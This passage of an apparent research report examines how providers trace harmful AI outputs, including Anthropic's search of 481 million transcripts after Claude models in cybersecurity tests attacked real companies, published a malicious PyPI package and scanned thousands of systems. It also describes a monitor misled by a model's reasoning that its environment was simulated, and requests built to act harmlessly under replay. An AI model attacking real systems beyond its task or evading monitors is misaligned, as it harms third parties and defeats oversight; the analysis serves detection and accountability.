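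Someone could also misuse a search to identify a person. For example, a company might send an email containing a hidden code to an anonymous critic. If the critic's AI assistant summarises the email, the code reaches a provider's log, and a search for it would reveal the critic's account. The match would be correct, but it would show only that the assistant read the email.

Chocron and colleagues recognise that tracing could be used for surveillance or retaliation. They propose accepting tracing requests only from approved investigators, recording every request so others can audit it, and having the provider review each case before revealing anyone's identity. This seems a reasonable minimum, but it protects a critic only if the reviewer asks for evidence of harm as well as a marker and a time.

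The protocol also assumes that the provider searches honestly. Chocron and colleagues think the law and concern for its reputation give it enough reason to do so. In the Hugging Face case, however, the provider, OpenAI, was also running the agents. It disclosed the connection within a day of finding it, but a provider in that position might not always be willing to report a match against itself. An investigator could check a provider's diligence by planting markers in their own test sessions and seeing whether the search finds them.

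Another objection is that a provider must keep people's conversations to search them, and whatever it keeps can leak or be used for something else. How long it must keep them depends on the search. When an investigator plants a marker, the provider searches soon afterwards, so a log of the last few hours may be enough. Chocron and colleagues' method needs only a temporary log, and they suggest keeping the classifier's inputs for no longer than the search window.

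A search can find the output only if the log goes back to when the model wrote it. Victims may take weeks to notice a fraud. The Hugging Face investigation was faster, but if OpenAI had deleted its records after seven days, most of those from the attack would have been gone by the time the companies made the connection.

Requests from customers whose content the provider doesn't store are harder to trace, but a planted marker could still work. If the investigator gives the provider the marker in advance, the provider can check incoming requests for it and record only the account that sent it.

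To search for outputs, the provider could store hashes of short passages instead of the text. Nobody could read the conversations from the hashes, and an exact copy of an output would still match. But a small change to every passage would prevent a match, and anyone with access to the hashes could test whether a customer had received a particular sentence. Customers who chose zero retention to protect confidential work might reasonably object to that too.

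## Anthropic's 2026 search of 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic began looking for unreported attacks by its own models, without a planted code or copied message to search for. OpenAI had just disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had also reached the internet from security tests that should have been sealed off from it. It searched transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did in each run of a test.

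### Three incidents in July and a fourth in August

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs, six of which involved break-ins to real systems. Staff began the review on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. Four of the six runs were of the same exercise and involved attacks on the same company. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

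An outside firm, Irregular, built these exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The exercise shut down an internal research model's target after 24 hours, so the model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems.

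The July review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. Anthropic used an agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. But the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Staff discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate.

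In one of these transcripts, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a conflicting network address. The model tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so didn't work. It then broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise.

Anthropic describes the 141,006 runs as those in which it believed Claude could have got online, so the missing transcripts were probably not among them. If so, Anthropic would not have found the missing transcripts by reading those runs more carefully.

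For most of the months between the January incident and its discovery, nobody was looking for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the delay as a sign of how expensive such searches are, and cost may have contributed.

### A cheap filter before the review

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to security, training exercises and the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start). A filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

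The four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts searched. If all seven passed the filter, they made up about 1 in 1.3 million of the transcripts Claude had to review, which is about 50 times the original rate but still extremely rare.

It also made the review affordable. If a transcript averages 10,000 tokens and a model costs $1 per million input tokens, reading all 481 million transcripts would cost about $4.8 million, compared with $92,000 for the 9.2 million that passed.

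If the filter passes a share *a* of the innocent transcripts, and the reviewer wrongly flags a share *f* of those, a search of *n* transcripts produces about

*n* × *a* × *f*

false alarms. The table shows what this means for Anthropic's search at different values of *f*. The last column assumes that the reviewer also finds all seven harmful runs.

| Innocent transcripts the reviewer wrongly flags | False alarms without the filter | False alarms with the filter | Precision with the filter |
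|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 million | 92,000 | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 481,000 | 9,200 | 0.08% |
| 0.01% | 48,100 | 920 | 0.8% |
| 0.001% | 4,810 | 92 | 7% |

Even a reviewer that wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless transcripts would raise about 920 false alarms, or more than 130 for every harmful run. Someone would have to check them all before Anthropic could conclude that a model had done something harmful, let alone notify a company.

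The reviewer's error rate has to be measured on transcripts that passed the filter. Those transcripts contain web addresses and other signs of internet access, so a reviewer may wrongly flag them more often than ordinary transcripts.

### Misses that no later stage can repair

A reviewer can correct the filter's false alarms but not its misses, because it never sees the transcripts that the filter rejects. If the filter passes a share *s*1 of the harmful transcripts and the reviewer recognises a share *s*2 of those, the whole search finds

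*s*1 × *s*2

of them. With a filter that passes 80% and a reviewer that recognises 99%, the search finds about 79%. A perfect reviewer would raise this only to 80%. The filter should therefore pass anything remotely suspicious, even if that means much more reading for the reviewer.

Choosing which transcripts to search excludes some of them, just as a filter does. Anthropic probably missed the January incident at this step in July, and it deliberately made the later search broad.

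The new filter could still have missed some cases. The internal research model, for example, reached the internet through machines inside the exercise. If a transcript of such a run recorded only the inside machine's address, a search for public addresses would not find that transcript.

A second filter that used different evidence would be more useful than reading a random sample of the rejected transcripts. If seven of the 472 million rejected transcripts were of harmful runs, a random sample of 100,000 would have only about a 0.15% chance of including any of them. The second filter could use network logs, for instance, which can record a connection to an outside machine even when the transcript doesn't. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed such logs more thoroughly.

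### What finding four known incidents proves

The later search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. If its sensitivity is *s* and it has the same independent chance of finding each incident, it finds all four with probability *s*^4. This is at least 5% only if *s* is at least

0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

The search found all four incidents, so we can be 95% confident only that it finds at least about 47% of such incidents. A search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

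Counting the seven runs instead would raise the figure to 65%, but Anthropic says the search found the four incidents and doesn't say that it found every run. The four runs that attacked the same company were also very similar, so a search that found one would probably find the others.

Even a sensitivity of 47% would make a large number of undiscovered incidents unlikely. A search with that sensitivity would miss all of five additional incidents only about 4% of the time, but it would miss a single additional incident 53% of the time.

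These calculations assume that any undiscovered incidents are as easy to find as the four known ones, which is doubtful. Anthropic designed the search after studying all four, so it knew what they looked like. All four happened in exercises run by the same firm, and two of the models got out by the same route. An incident in a different kind of test could be much harder to recognise.

The July review gives a less favorable measure, since it found three of the four incidents now known. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the review's sensitivity was at least about 25%. If some incidents remain undiscovered, the share it found could be lower than three in four.

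The statement also covers only incidents of similar or worse severity and gives no count of milder ones. Anthropic's search presumably didn't include tests that other organisations ran. In one of these tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

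### Planting more test cases

Anthropic could measure the search's sensitivity much better by planting transcripts of known attacks among the others. The formula used for the four incidents gives the following results if the search finds every planted case:

| Planted cases, all found | Sensitivity is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Anthropic already has transcripts it could use to test the search. To study the incidents, it built a simulated exercise and ran each of several models through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, or about 123 transcripts. Staff would have to remove obvious signs of simulation from these transcripts and plant them before the filter runs, because giving them directly to the reviewer would not show what the filter misses.

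The planted cases should also differ from one another, because a hundred near-copies of the PyPI attack would test only whether the search can find that attack. Some should leave out web addresses, come from ordinary programming tasks, or contain a single harmful action in a very long run. Planting can't measure how well the search finds kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, but when the search misses a planted case, the staff learn what to fix.

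Some planted cases should contain persuasive excuses. Anthropic tested one of its existing model-based monitors for dangerous behaviour on the PyPI transcript. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

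But removing the reasoning would not always help. In the internal research model's transcript, the monitor reacted only where the model wrote that it had done harm. It would be safer to have the reviewer judge each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to keep the transcript if either review finds a problem. This could double the cost of the review and would raise more false alarms.

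The investigators who studied OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face intrusion also had trouble with AI reviewers. They relied heavily on AI agents because they had too much material to read themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators had to reconstruct what many agents did together, which is harder than checking one transcript for a break-in, but Greenblatt's experience is another reason to test an AI reviewer before trusting it when it reports no break-in.

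### Editing a transcript and running it again

After finding the harmful runs, researchers still didn't know why the models had attacked real systems. The models' explanation was that the targets were part of the exercise. To test this, the researchers edited the transcripts and ran the models again.

Anthropic cut a transcript off shortly before an important decision, edited the last result the model had seen or added a new message, and ran the model from there many times. For reruns of several steps, another Claude model simulated the responses of the computers involved, so the reruns didn't attack real systems again. A grading model then judged whether the original model still took the harmful action. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edits more than the rate of harmful actions for any one edit, since a grader that is too strict will probably be too strict about every version.

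At action 67 of about 1,900 in the PyPI transcript, Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The researchers added evidence that the internet was real, such as details of genuine security certificates. This edit raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, much the same as without the edit. If it had been attacking because it believed it was in a simulation, the attack rate should have fallen.

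Telling the model plainly that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns. Such statements may have had less effect in AISI's tests. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, an Italian news report, says that telling the model a real person was on the other side did not reduce its attacks.

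The model's own recent actions also affected the result. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the last thing it had read was a reminder to leave everything outside the exercise alone. It stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder.

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real, so the researchers also tested whether permission affected its behaviour. The table shows how often the model still engaged with the company's systems after each edit.

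| Edit | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Domain record showing an established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner on the system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Message to the model forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per edit. If so, the model engaged with the company in 33 reruns without an edit and 11 with the banner, a difference far too large to be chance. Adding more evidence that the company was real had almost no effect. Opus 4.7 had apparently assumed it was allowed to attack any system it could reach, and it stopped or held back when something contradicted this.

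The internal research model had stopped by itself after recognising a real company's name, and in July Anthropic counted this in the model's favour. When researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It never did so when they replaced the real company's name with a fictional one. The name seems to have mattered, but luck also played a part in the model stopping when it did.

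It might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have stopped within about 120 actions half the time. But if whatever made it continue once also made it continue again, it could have gone on much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

The researchers also wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning themselves. The model always backed off when they wrote that the target was real, and never did when they wrote that everything was simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%. Inserting text may therefore change what a model does by itself, so a fair comparison needs a neutral insertion as well as an unedited transcript.

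These reruns show what could have changed a model's behaviour at a particular point, but not what first led it there. Each started from a transcript containing hours of the model's earlier decisions, and the reminder experiment shows how strongly those can influence the next one. The researchers have not yet rerun the January incident.

The results changed Anthropic's account of the incidents. In July, Anthropic had called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). In September, it still blamed the misconfiguration for giving the models access to the internet, but it also found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly, even when this could do harm.

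### METR's independent investigation

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The investigation was to last eight weeks at first, with an option to extend it. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. METR could use this access to check Anthropic's search as well as its explanation, for example by using a different filter.

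METR has since published other work on Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. A METR report of 5 November examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, describes that report as separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

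## Keeping false attributions rare in a worked log of one million requests

If an investigator runs a test with 95% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate on every request in the example log, it will flag 9 or 10 of the 10 harmful requests and about 1,000 innocent ones. The test's precision is under 1%, so if someone suspended the account behind each flagged request, nearly all the suspensions would be mistakes.

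A second test of the same quality raises the precision from about 1% to about 90% if its errors are independent of the first test's. It only has to cover the 1,010 or so flagged requests. It confirms nine of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms about one of the 1,000 innocent ones.

Requiring a harmful request to test positive twice means that more harmful requests are missed. Dorfman's design has the same effect, since it counts a person as infected only after a positive pool and a positive individual test. Aldridge and Ellis give formulas for this. If 100 of 100,000 people are infected and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, individual testing misses 20 infected people and wrongly flags about 500 healthy ones. Dorfman's design misses 36 but wrongly flags only about 16. Requiring two positive results at most doubles the number of misses.

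### When both tests make the same mistakes

The 90% figure depends on the second test wrongly confirming only 0.1% of the first test's 1,000 false alarms. The true rate may be much higher, because these requests have already produced false positives on one test.

| Share of first false alarms that the second test repeats | Innocent requests still named | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 1 | 90% |
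| 1% | 10 | 47% |
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 30% | 300 | 3% |

If 30% of the false alarms persist, the second test has achieved very little.

Aldridge and Ellis explain how shared errors arise in medicine. If a laboratory gets a wrong result because of faulty equipment, a repeat test may well be right. But if somebody took the swab badly, every test on that swab is likely to miss the infection, and only a new swab would help.

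A second model, or the same model with a different prompt, is likely to repeat the first reviewer's mistake because it reads the same text. For example, any model may wrongly flag a toxicology student's question about poisons. A replay is a better second test because its result doesn't depend on how alarming the request sounds. It can still be wrong, for example if the harmful output sometimes occurs without the request, but there is little reason for that to happen more often with the requests the first reviewer misjudged.

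An investigator can measure how many errors two tests share by running the second test on first-stage false alarms that people have already checked. If the second test clears all 299 of them, the investigator can be 95% confident that it repeats fewer than 1% of the first test's false alarms. Precision could still be as low as 47%, as the table shows. Showing that the share is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checked false alarms, three times as many as the first review of this log produces.

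### How much evidence one request needs

The same reasoning shows how much evidence the investigator needs against a single request. Before any test, the odds that a particular request in the example log is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the request is harmful / probability of the evidence if it is innocent

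To be 99% confident, the investigator needs odds of 99 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 99 × 100,000, or about ten million. A positive result from the review has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.001 = 950, so a request that the review flags still almost certainly did not cause the output.

Replays can supply the rest of the evidence. Suppose the harmful output occurs in 95% of replays that include a harmful request and in 0.1% of replays that include an innocent one. The likelihood ratios of independent replays multiply, and a replay without the harmful output has a ratio of 0.05/0.999, or about 0.05.

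| Replays in which the output recurred | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 950 | 0.9% |
| 2 of 2 | about 900,000 | 90% |
| 3 of 3 | about 860 million | 99.99% |
| 3 of 4 | about 43 million | 99.8% |

Three recurrences in three replays are therefore more than enough, even without the review. They would still be enough if a harmful request reproduced the output in only 22% of replays, because 0.22³/0.001³ is just over ten million.

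The background rate of 0.1% matters more because the calculation cubes it. If the true rate were 1%, three recurrences would still leave roughly a one in ten chance that the request did not cause the output. The investigator can measure the rate by running the system many times without any of the suspected requests. If the output occurs in 3 of 3,000 such runs, the rate could plausibly be as high as 0.26%, and three recurrences would still give a likelihood ratio of about 50 million. But if a single fault could affect all three replays, together they provide little more evidence than one replay.

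A practical rule for the 1,010 suspects is therefore to replay each one until the output has recurred three times or has failed to recur twice. Nearly all the innocent requests drop out after two replays, so the whole list takes about 2,030 replays. At five minutes per replay, with 100 running at a time, that is under two hours. The review and the replays together find about 9.4 of the ten harmful requests, and the expected number of false attributions is far below one. That last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because most of the remaining risk comes from mistakes the calculation leaves out, such as a badly restored system.

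### Choosing a threshold for a million tests

Many tests give a score instead of a yes or no, so the investigator has to choose a cutoff. Investigators commonly convert each score into a p-value, the probability that a request that did not cause the output would score at least as high. In a log of one million requests, about 1,000 such requests will have p-values below 0.001 by chance.

The Bonferroni method divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. For a 5% risk and a million requests, the investigator names only requests with a p-value of at most 0.05/1,000,000, or 1 in 20 million. The probability of naming any request that didn't contribute to the output is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

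Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict method in 1995. The investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with

*i* × 0.05 / 1,000,000

then finds the last rank at which the p-value is no larger than this limit, and names that request and every one ranked above it. Here are the ten smallest p-values from an invented search, in billionths:

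| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 150 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 200 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 250 |
| 6 | 180 | 50 | 300 |
| 7 | 370 | 50 | 350 |
| 8 | 390 | 50 | 400 |
| 9 | 420 | 50 | 450 |
| 10 | 900 | 50 | 500 |

Bonferroni selects three requests and Benjamini–Hochberg selects nine. The nine include rank 7, even though its p-value is over its own limit, because Benjamini–Hochberg selects every request up to the last rank that is within its limit, which here is rank 9.

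Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the average share of wrongly named requests at or below 5% over many searches. For lists of ten requests, that allows about one wrongly named request in every two lists. This limit is guaranteed only if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. The method suits a list of requests that will be checked further, but Bonferroni is safer if the provider will suspend accounts without another test.

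Both methods need accurate p-values, which are hard to get when they are very small. The investigator usually compares each request's score with the scores of *N* requests known to be innocent, and the smallest p-value this can give is 1/(*N* + 1). Reaching the Bonferroni limit requires about 20 million known-innocent requests, 20 times the size of the log. Even the Benjamini–Hochberg limit at rank 10 requires two million.

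The investigator can't simply use 20 million requests from another month. At the same prevalence, about 200 of them would be harmful, and their high scores would make the harmful requests in the example log look ordinary. The investigator would first have to find and remove those 200, which is the same problem with 20 times as many requests.

Replays avoid this difficulty because the investigator can multiply the probabilities of independent replays. Three recurrences have a background probability of one in a billion, but the investigator needed only 3,000 runs to measure the rate for a single replay.

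### Estimating how many harmful requests there are

These calculations relied on knowing that ten requests are harmful, but a real investigator wouldn't know the number. Pooled tests can estimate it without identifying any of the harmful requests. *Adaptive Group Testing Algorithms to Estimate the Number of Defectives* (Bshouty, 2017) mentions studies that used pooled tests to estimate the share of mosquitoes carrying yellow fever, and another that estimated the prevalence of a rare disease while keeping the patients anonymous. A provider could likewise estimate how much misuse its log contains before deciding whether to search for the people responsible.

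Khattab's formula for the number of attackers works here too. Suppose the investigator puts each request into each of 200 pools with probability *q* = 7%, and 103 pools are positive. Then

*k* ≈ ln(1 − 103/200) / ln(1 − 0.07) ≈ 10

With 200 pools, chance variation puts the number of harmful requests between about 8 and 12.

The investigator first has to choose a useful pool size, since nothing can be learned if every pool is positive or every pool is negative. One way is to test a few pools of each size, doubling from one request up to the whole log, and look for the size at which positive results become common. A million requests need about 20 sizes. *A tight lower bound on non-adaptive group testing estimation* (2023) proves that the number of tests in any fixed design has to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of requests, so no fixed design can do fundamentally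 better. If the investigator already knows that the number of responsible requests is between 1 and 1,000, about ten sizes are enough.

Wrong results can ruin the estimate. A share 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k* of the pools should contain a harmful request. With a sensitivity *s* and a false-positive rate *f*, the expected share of positive pools is

*f* + (*s* − *f*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*)

False positives hardly matter when half the pools are positive. But if a model can read only 25 requests at a time, the log makes 40,000 pools. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 40 harmless pools test positive, along with 9 or 10 harmful ones. The number of false positives could easily be 30 or 50 by chance, so after subtracting the expected 40, the investigator knows only that the log contains between zero and about 23 harmful requests.

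Reviewing requests individually is even worse. If the investigator believes the false-positive rate is 0.10% when it is really 0.11%, the estimated number of harmful requests will be about 100 too high.

### Pooled tests that err at random

Wrong test results also complicate decoding. In the simplest model, called symmetric noise, each pooled test is wrong with the same probability whether or not the pool contains a harmful request.

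In the error-free design described earlier, with 290 pools and each request in 20 of them, COMP cleared every request that appeared in a negative pool. If 10% of the results are wrong, COMP keeps a harmful request as a suspect only if all 20 of its pools correctly test positive. The probability of that is 0.9^20, or 12%, so COMP would find about one of the ten harmful requests.

Chan and colleagues analyse a version of COMP that tolerates some negative results. It counts how many of a request's pools are positive and names the request if the share is at least

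1 − *ε*(1 + *τ*)

where *ε* is the error rate and *τ* sets how much extra error the rule allows. A higher *τ* leads to fewer misses but more false attributions.

When half the pools are positive, about 50% of an innocent request's pools are positive, compared with 90% of a harmful one's. Putting each request into 70 of 1,050 pools is enough to distinguish the two across a million requests. If the investigator names every request with at least 55 positive pools out of 70, about one innocent request will be named by chance, and the probability of finding all ten harmful ones is about 99%.

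Errors of 10% therefore make this simple method use about 3.6 times as many tests, although they raise the theoretical minimum only from 178 to about 334. For a 1% risk of any mistake, the formula that Chan and colleagues prove gives roughly 14,000 tests, compared with about 500 for error-free COMP. That many tests are guaranteed to be enough, but the direct calculation for the example log shows that far fewer will do.

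Scarlett adds a second round that checks for both false attributions and missed requests. The investigator tests each named request several times individually and accepts the majority result, and also tests new pools of the remaining requests to find any that the first round missed. If each test has a 10% chance of error, testing ten named requests nine times each keeps the chance of any wrong majority below 1% and takes only 90 tests.

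Errors that somebody causes deliberately are harder to correct. *Noise-Resilient Group Testing* (Cheraghchi, 2008) studies the worst case, in which an opponent chooses which results are wrong. A fixed design can tolerate false positives in a large share of its pools and still produce a short list that includes every harmful item. A second round can then check each item on the list individually. But the design can tolerate false negatives in only about one pool in *k*.

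In the example log, each request is in only 70 of the 1,050 pools. An attacker who can make those 70 results negative, about 7% of the total, can hide the request completely, because the other 980 pools don't contain it. An attacker might do this by writing a request that behaves harmlessly whenever it detects a replay.

### Harmful requests that large pools hide

Random errors tend to cancel out over many pools, but errors from dilution may not, because a weak item may go unnoticed in every large pool that contains it. Aldridge and Ellis consider it fairly safe to ignore dilution in virus tests with pools of up to 10 samples, but less safe with pools of 100 or more.

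Li, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recovery of Sparse Support in Constrained Group Testing*, simulated this with 5,000 people, ten of them infected. Each pool's viral load was the average load of its samples, with small errors in the volumes. A pool tested positive only if its load reached a detection limit. As in reality, infected people carried vastly different amounts of virus.

Their decoder adds one point to a person's score for each positive pool and subtracts ten for each negative one, then picks the people with the highest scores. It does slightly better than COMP and DD because a single negative result doesn't automatically clear anyone. If the number of infected people is unknown, the decoder sorts the scores and picks everyone above the largest gap.

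Dilution still caused many failures. The table shows how often the decoder found all ten infected people when pools held 156 samples on average. The last two columns are calculated from the distribution of viral loads, assuming one infected sample in a pool of average size.

| Detection limit (virus copies per ml) | Found all ten | Infected samples too weak to detect in the pool | Chance that none of ten is too weak |
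|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 10 | 70% | 4.0% | 66% |
| 50 | 41% | 8.6% | 41% |
| 100 | 31% | 11.5% | 29% |

The second and fourth columns almost agree, so nearly all the failures seem to come from samples too weak to turn an average pool positive. No decoder can do much about those failures, and doubling the number of pools from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the success rate only from 88% to 88.7%. Smaller pools would help, but the laboratory would have to run more tests to keep each person in the same number of pools.

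A method can find every infected person and still falsely name many others, so an investigator should ask what "success" means. With 1,000 tests, a method called fast splitting found all ten infected people in 86% of trials, almost as often as the new decoder. But it named about 700 people to find those ten, a precision of 1.4%, compared with 98.8% for the new decoder.

In a request log, the weak samples are harmful requests that look ordinary. A model reading 25 requests at once may notice a blunt demand for a weapon but overlook a polite question with a dangerous purpose, and it may overlook that question again in the next batch. Some of these misses are probably random, since Xie and Alanwar found that reshuffling changes verdicts. To find out how many aren't random, an investigator can put the same subtle request into many batches of several sizes. If the model overlooks it in nearly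 all the large batches, repeating the review with new large batches won't find it, and the investigator needs smaller ones.

### Right answers without support

Even when an investigator names the right request, the evidence may not support the conclusion. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* by having two models investigate the logs of agents that worked for a simulated bank.

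Before each action, the agents had to list the inputs they relied on, using short labels such as "in-3". In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing "in-3". The investigating models had to say which earlier record the label referred to. A table in the full log linked each label to a record, but the researchers removed the table from some of the copies they gave the models.

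In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer without that table, so the correct response was to say that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a record in 26 of them, and it was the right record in 22. GPT-5.6 Luna named a record in 21 and was right in 12.

These guesses were reasonable, because if an account number appears in only one earlier record, the agent's label probably refers to that record. Sonnet also correctly found every earlier record that contained the number. But a test that scored only the final answers would have counted the 22 correct guesses as successful investigations, and anyone relying on such guesses would have been wrong in four of 26 cases.

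Both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases, so agreement between them did not safeguard against unsupported answers. This is another form of shared error, because two models that fill a gap with the same assumption provide hardly more evidence than one.

With the table restored, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. Both still made some unsupported claims. A simple program that looked up the labels and matched the text got all 64 cases right when it had the table. Without the table, it correctly reported insufficient evidence in the 28 cases that needed the table. An investigator should use such a program for any step that only requires matching identifiers.

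The study used one simulated bank and 13 kinds of task, and the researchers removed the tables themselves, so the results don't show how often real logs lack them. A correct citation also doesn't prove causation, because an agent may cite a record that didn't influence what it did.

### What to record before suspending an account

Yun and colleagues recommend keeping the user's actual request, the original tool calls and results in order, the agent's explanations (marked as generated text), and the table that links labels to records. For each finding, investigators should state which evidence they had at the time. They should also distinguish between a search that found nothing, a field missing from the log, and evidence insufficient to decide.

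An attribution also depends on how the search was done and how reliable its tests were. For one request in the example log, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Request 412,307 caused the flagged output |
| Links | Identifiers of the request, output, session and account, and the log entries that connect them |
| Search | One million requests reviewed individually, 1,009 flagged |
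| Errors of the review | 95% sensitivity and 0.1% false positives, with the samples used to measure them |
| Replays with the request | Output recurred in 3 of 4, including the one clean replay |
| Replays without any suspect | Output occurred in 3 of 3,000 |
| Still unknown | Whether the account's owner wrote the request or a web page inserted it |

The clean replay belongs in the record because omitting it would make the evidence look 20 times stronger. The number of requests searched also belongs there because searching more requests produces more false alarms by chance.

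The record should also include how many of the account's own requests the search covered. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an innocent account has a 1% chance of at least one false alarm in the first review if it made ten requests, and a 63% chance if it made 1,000. A provider that suspended accounts after a single alarm would therefore mostly punish its heaviest users.
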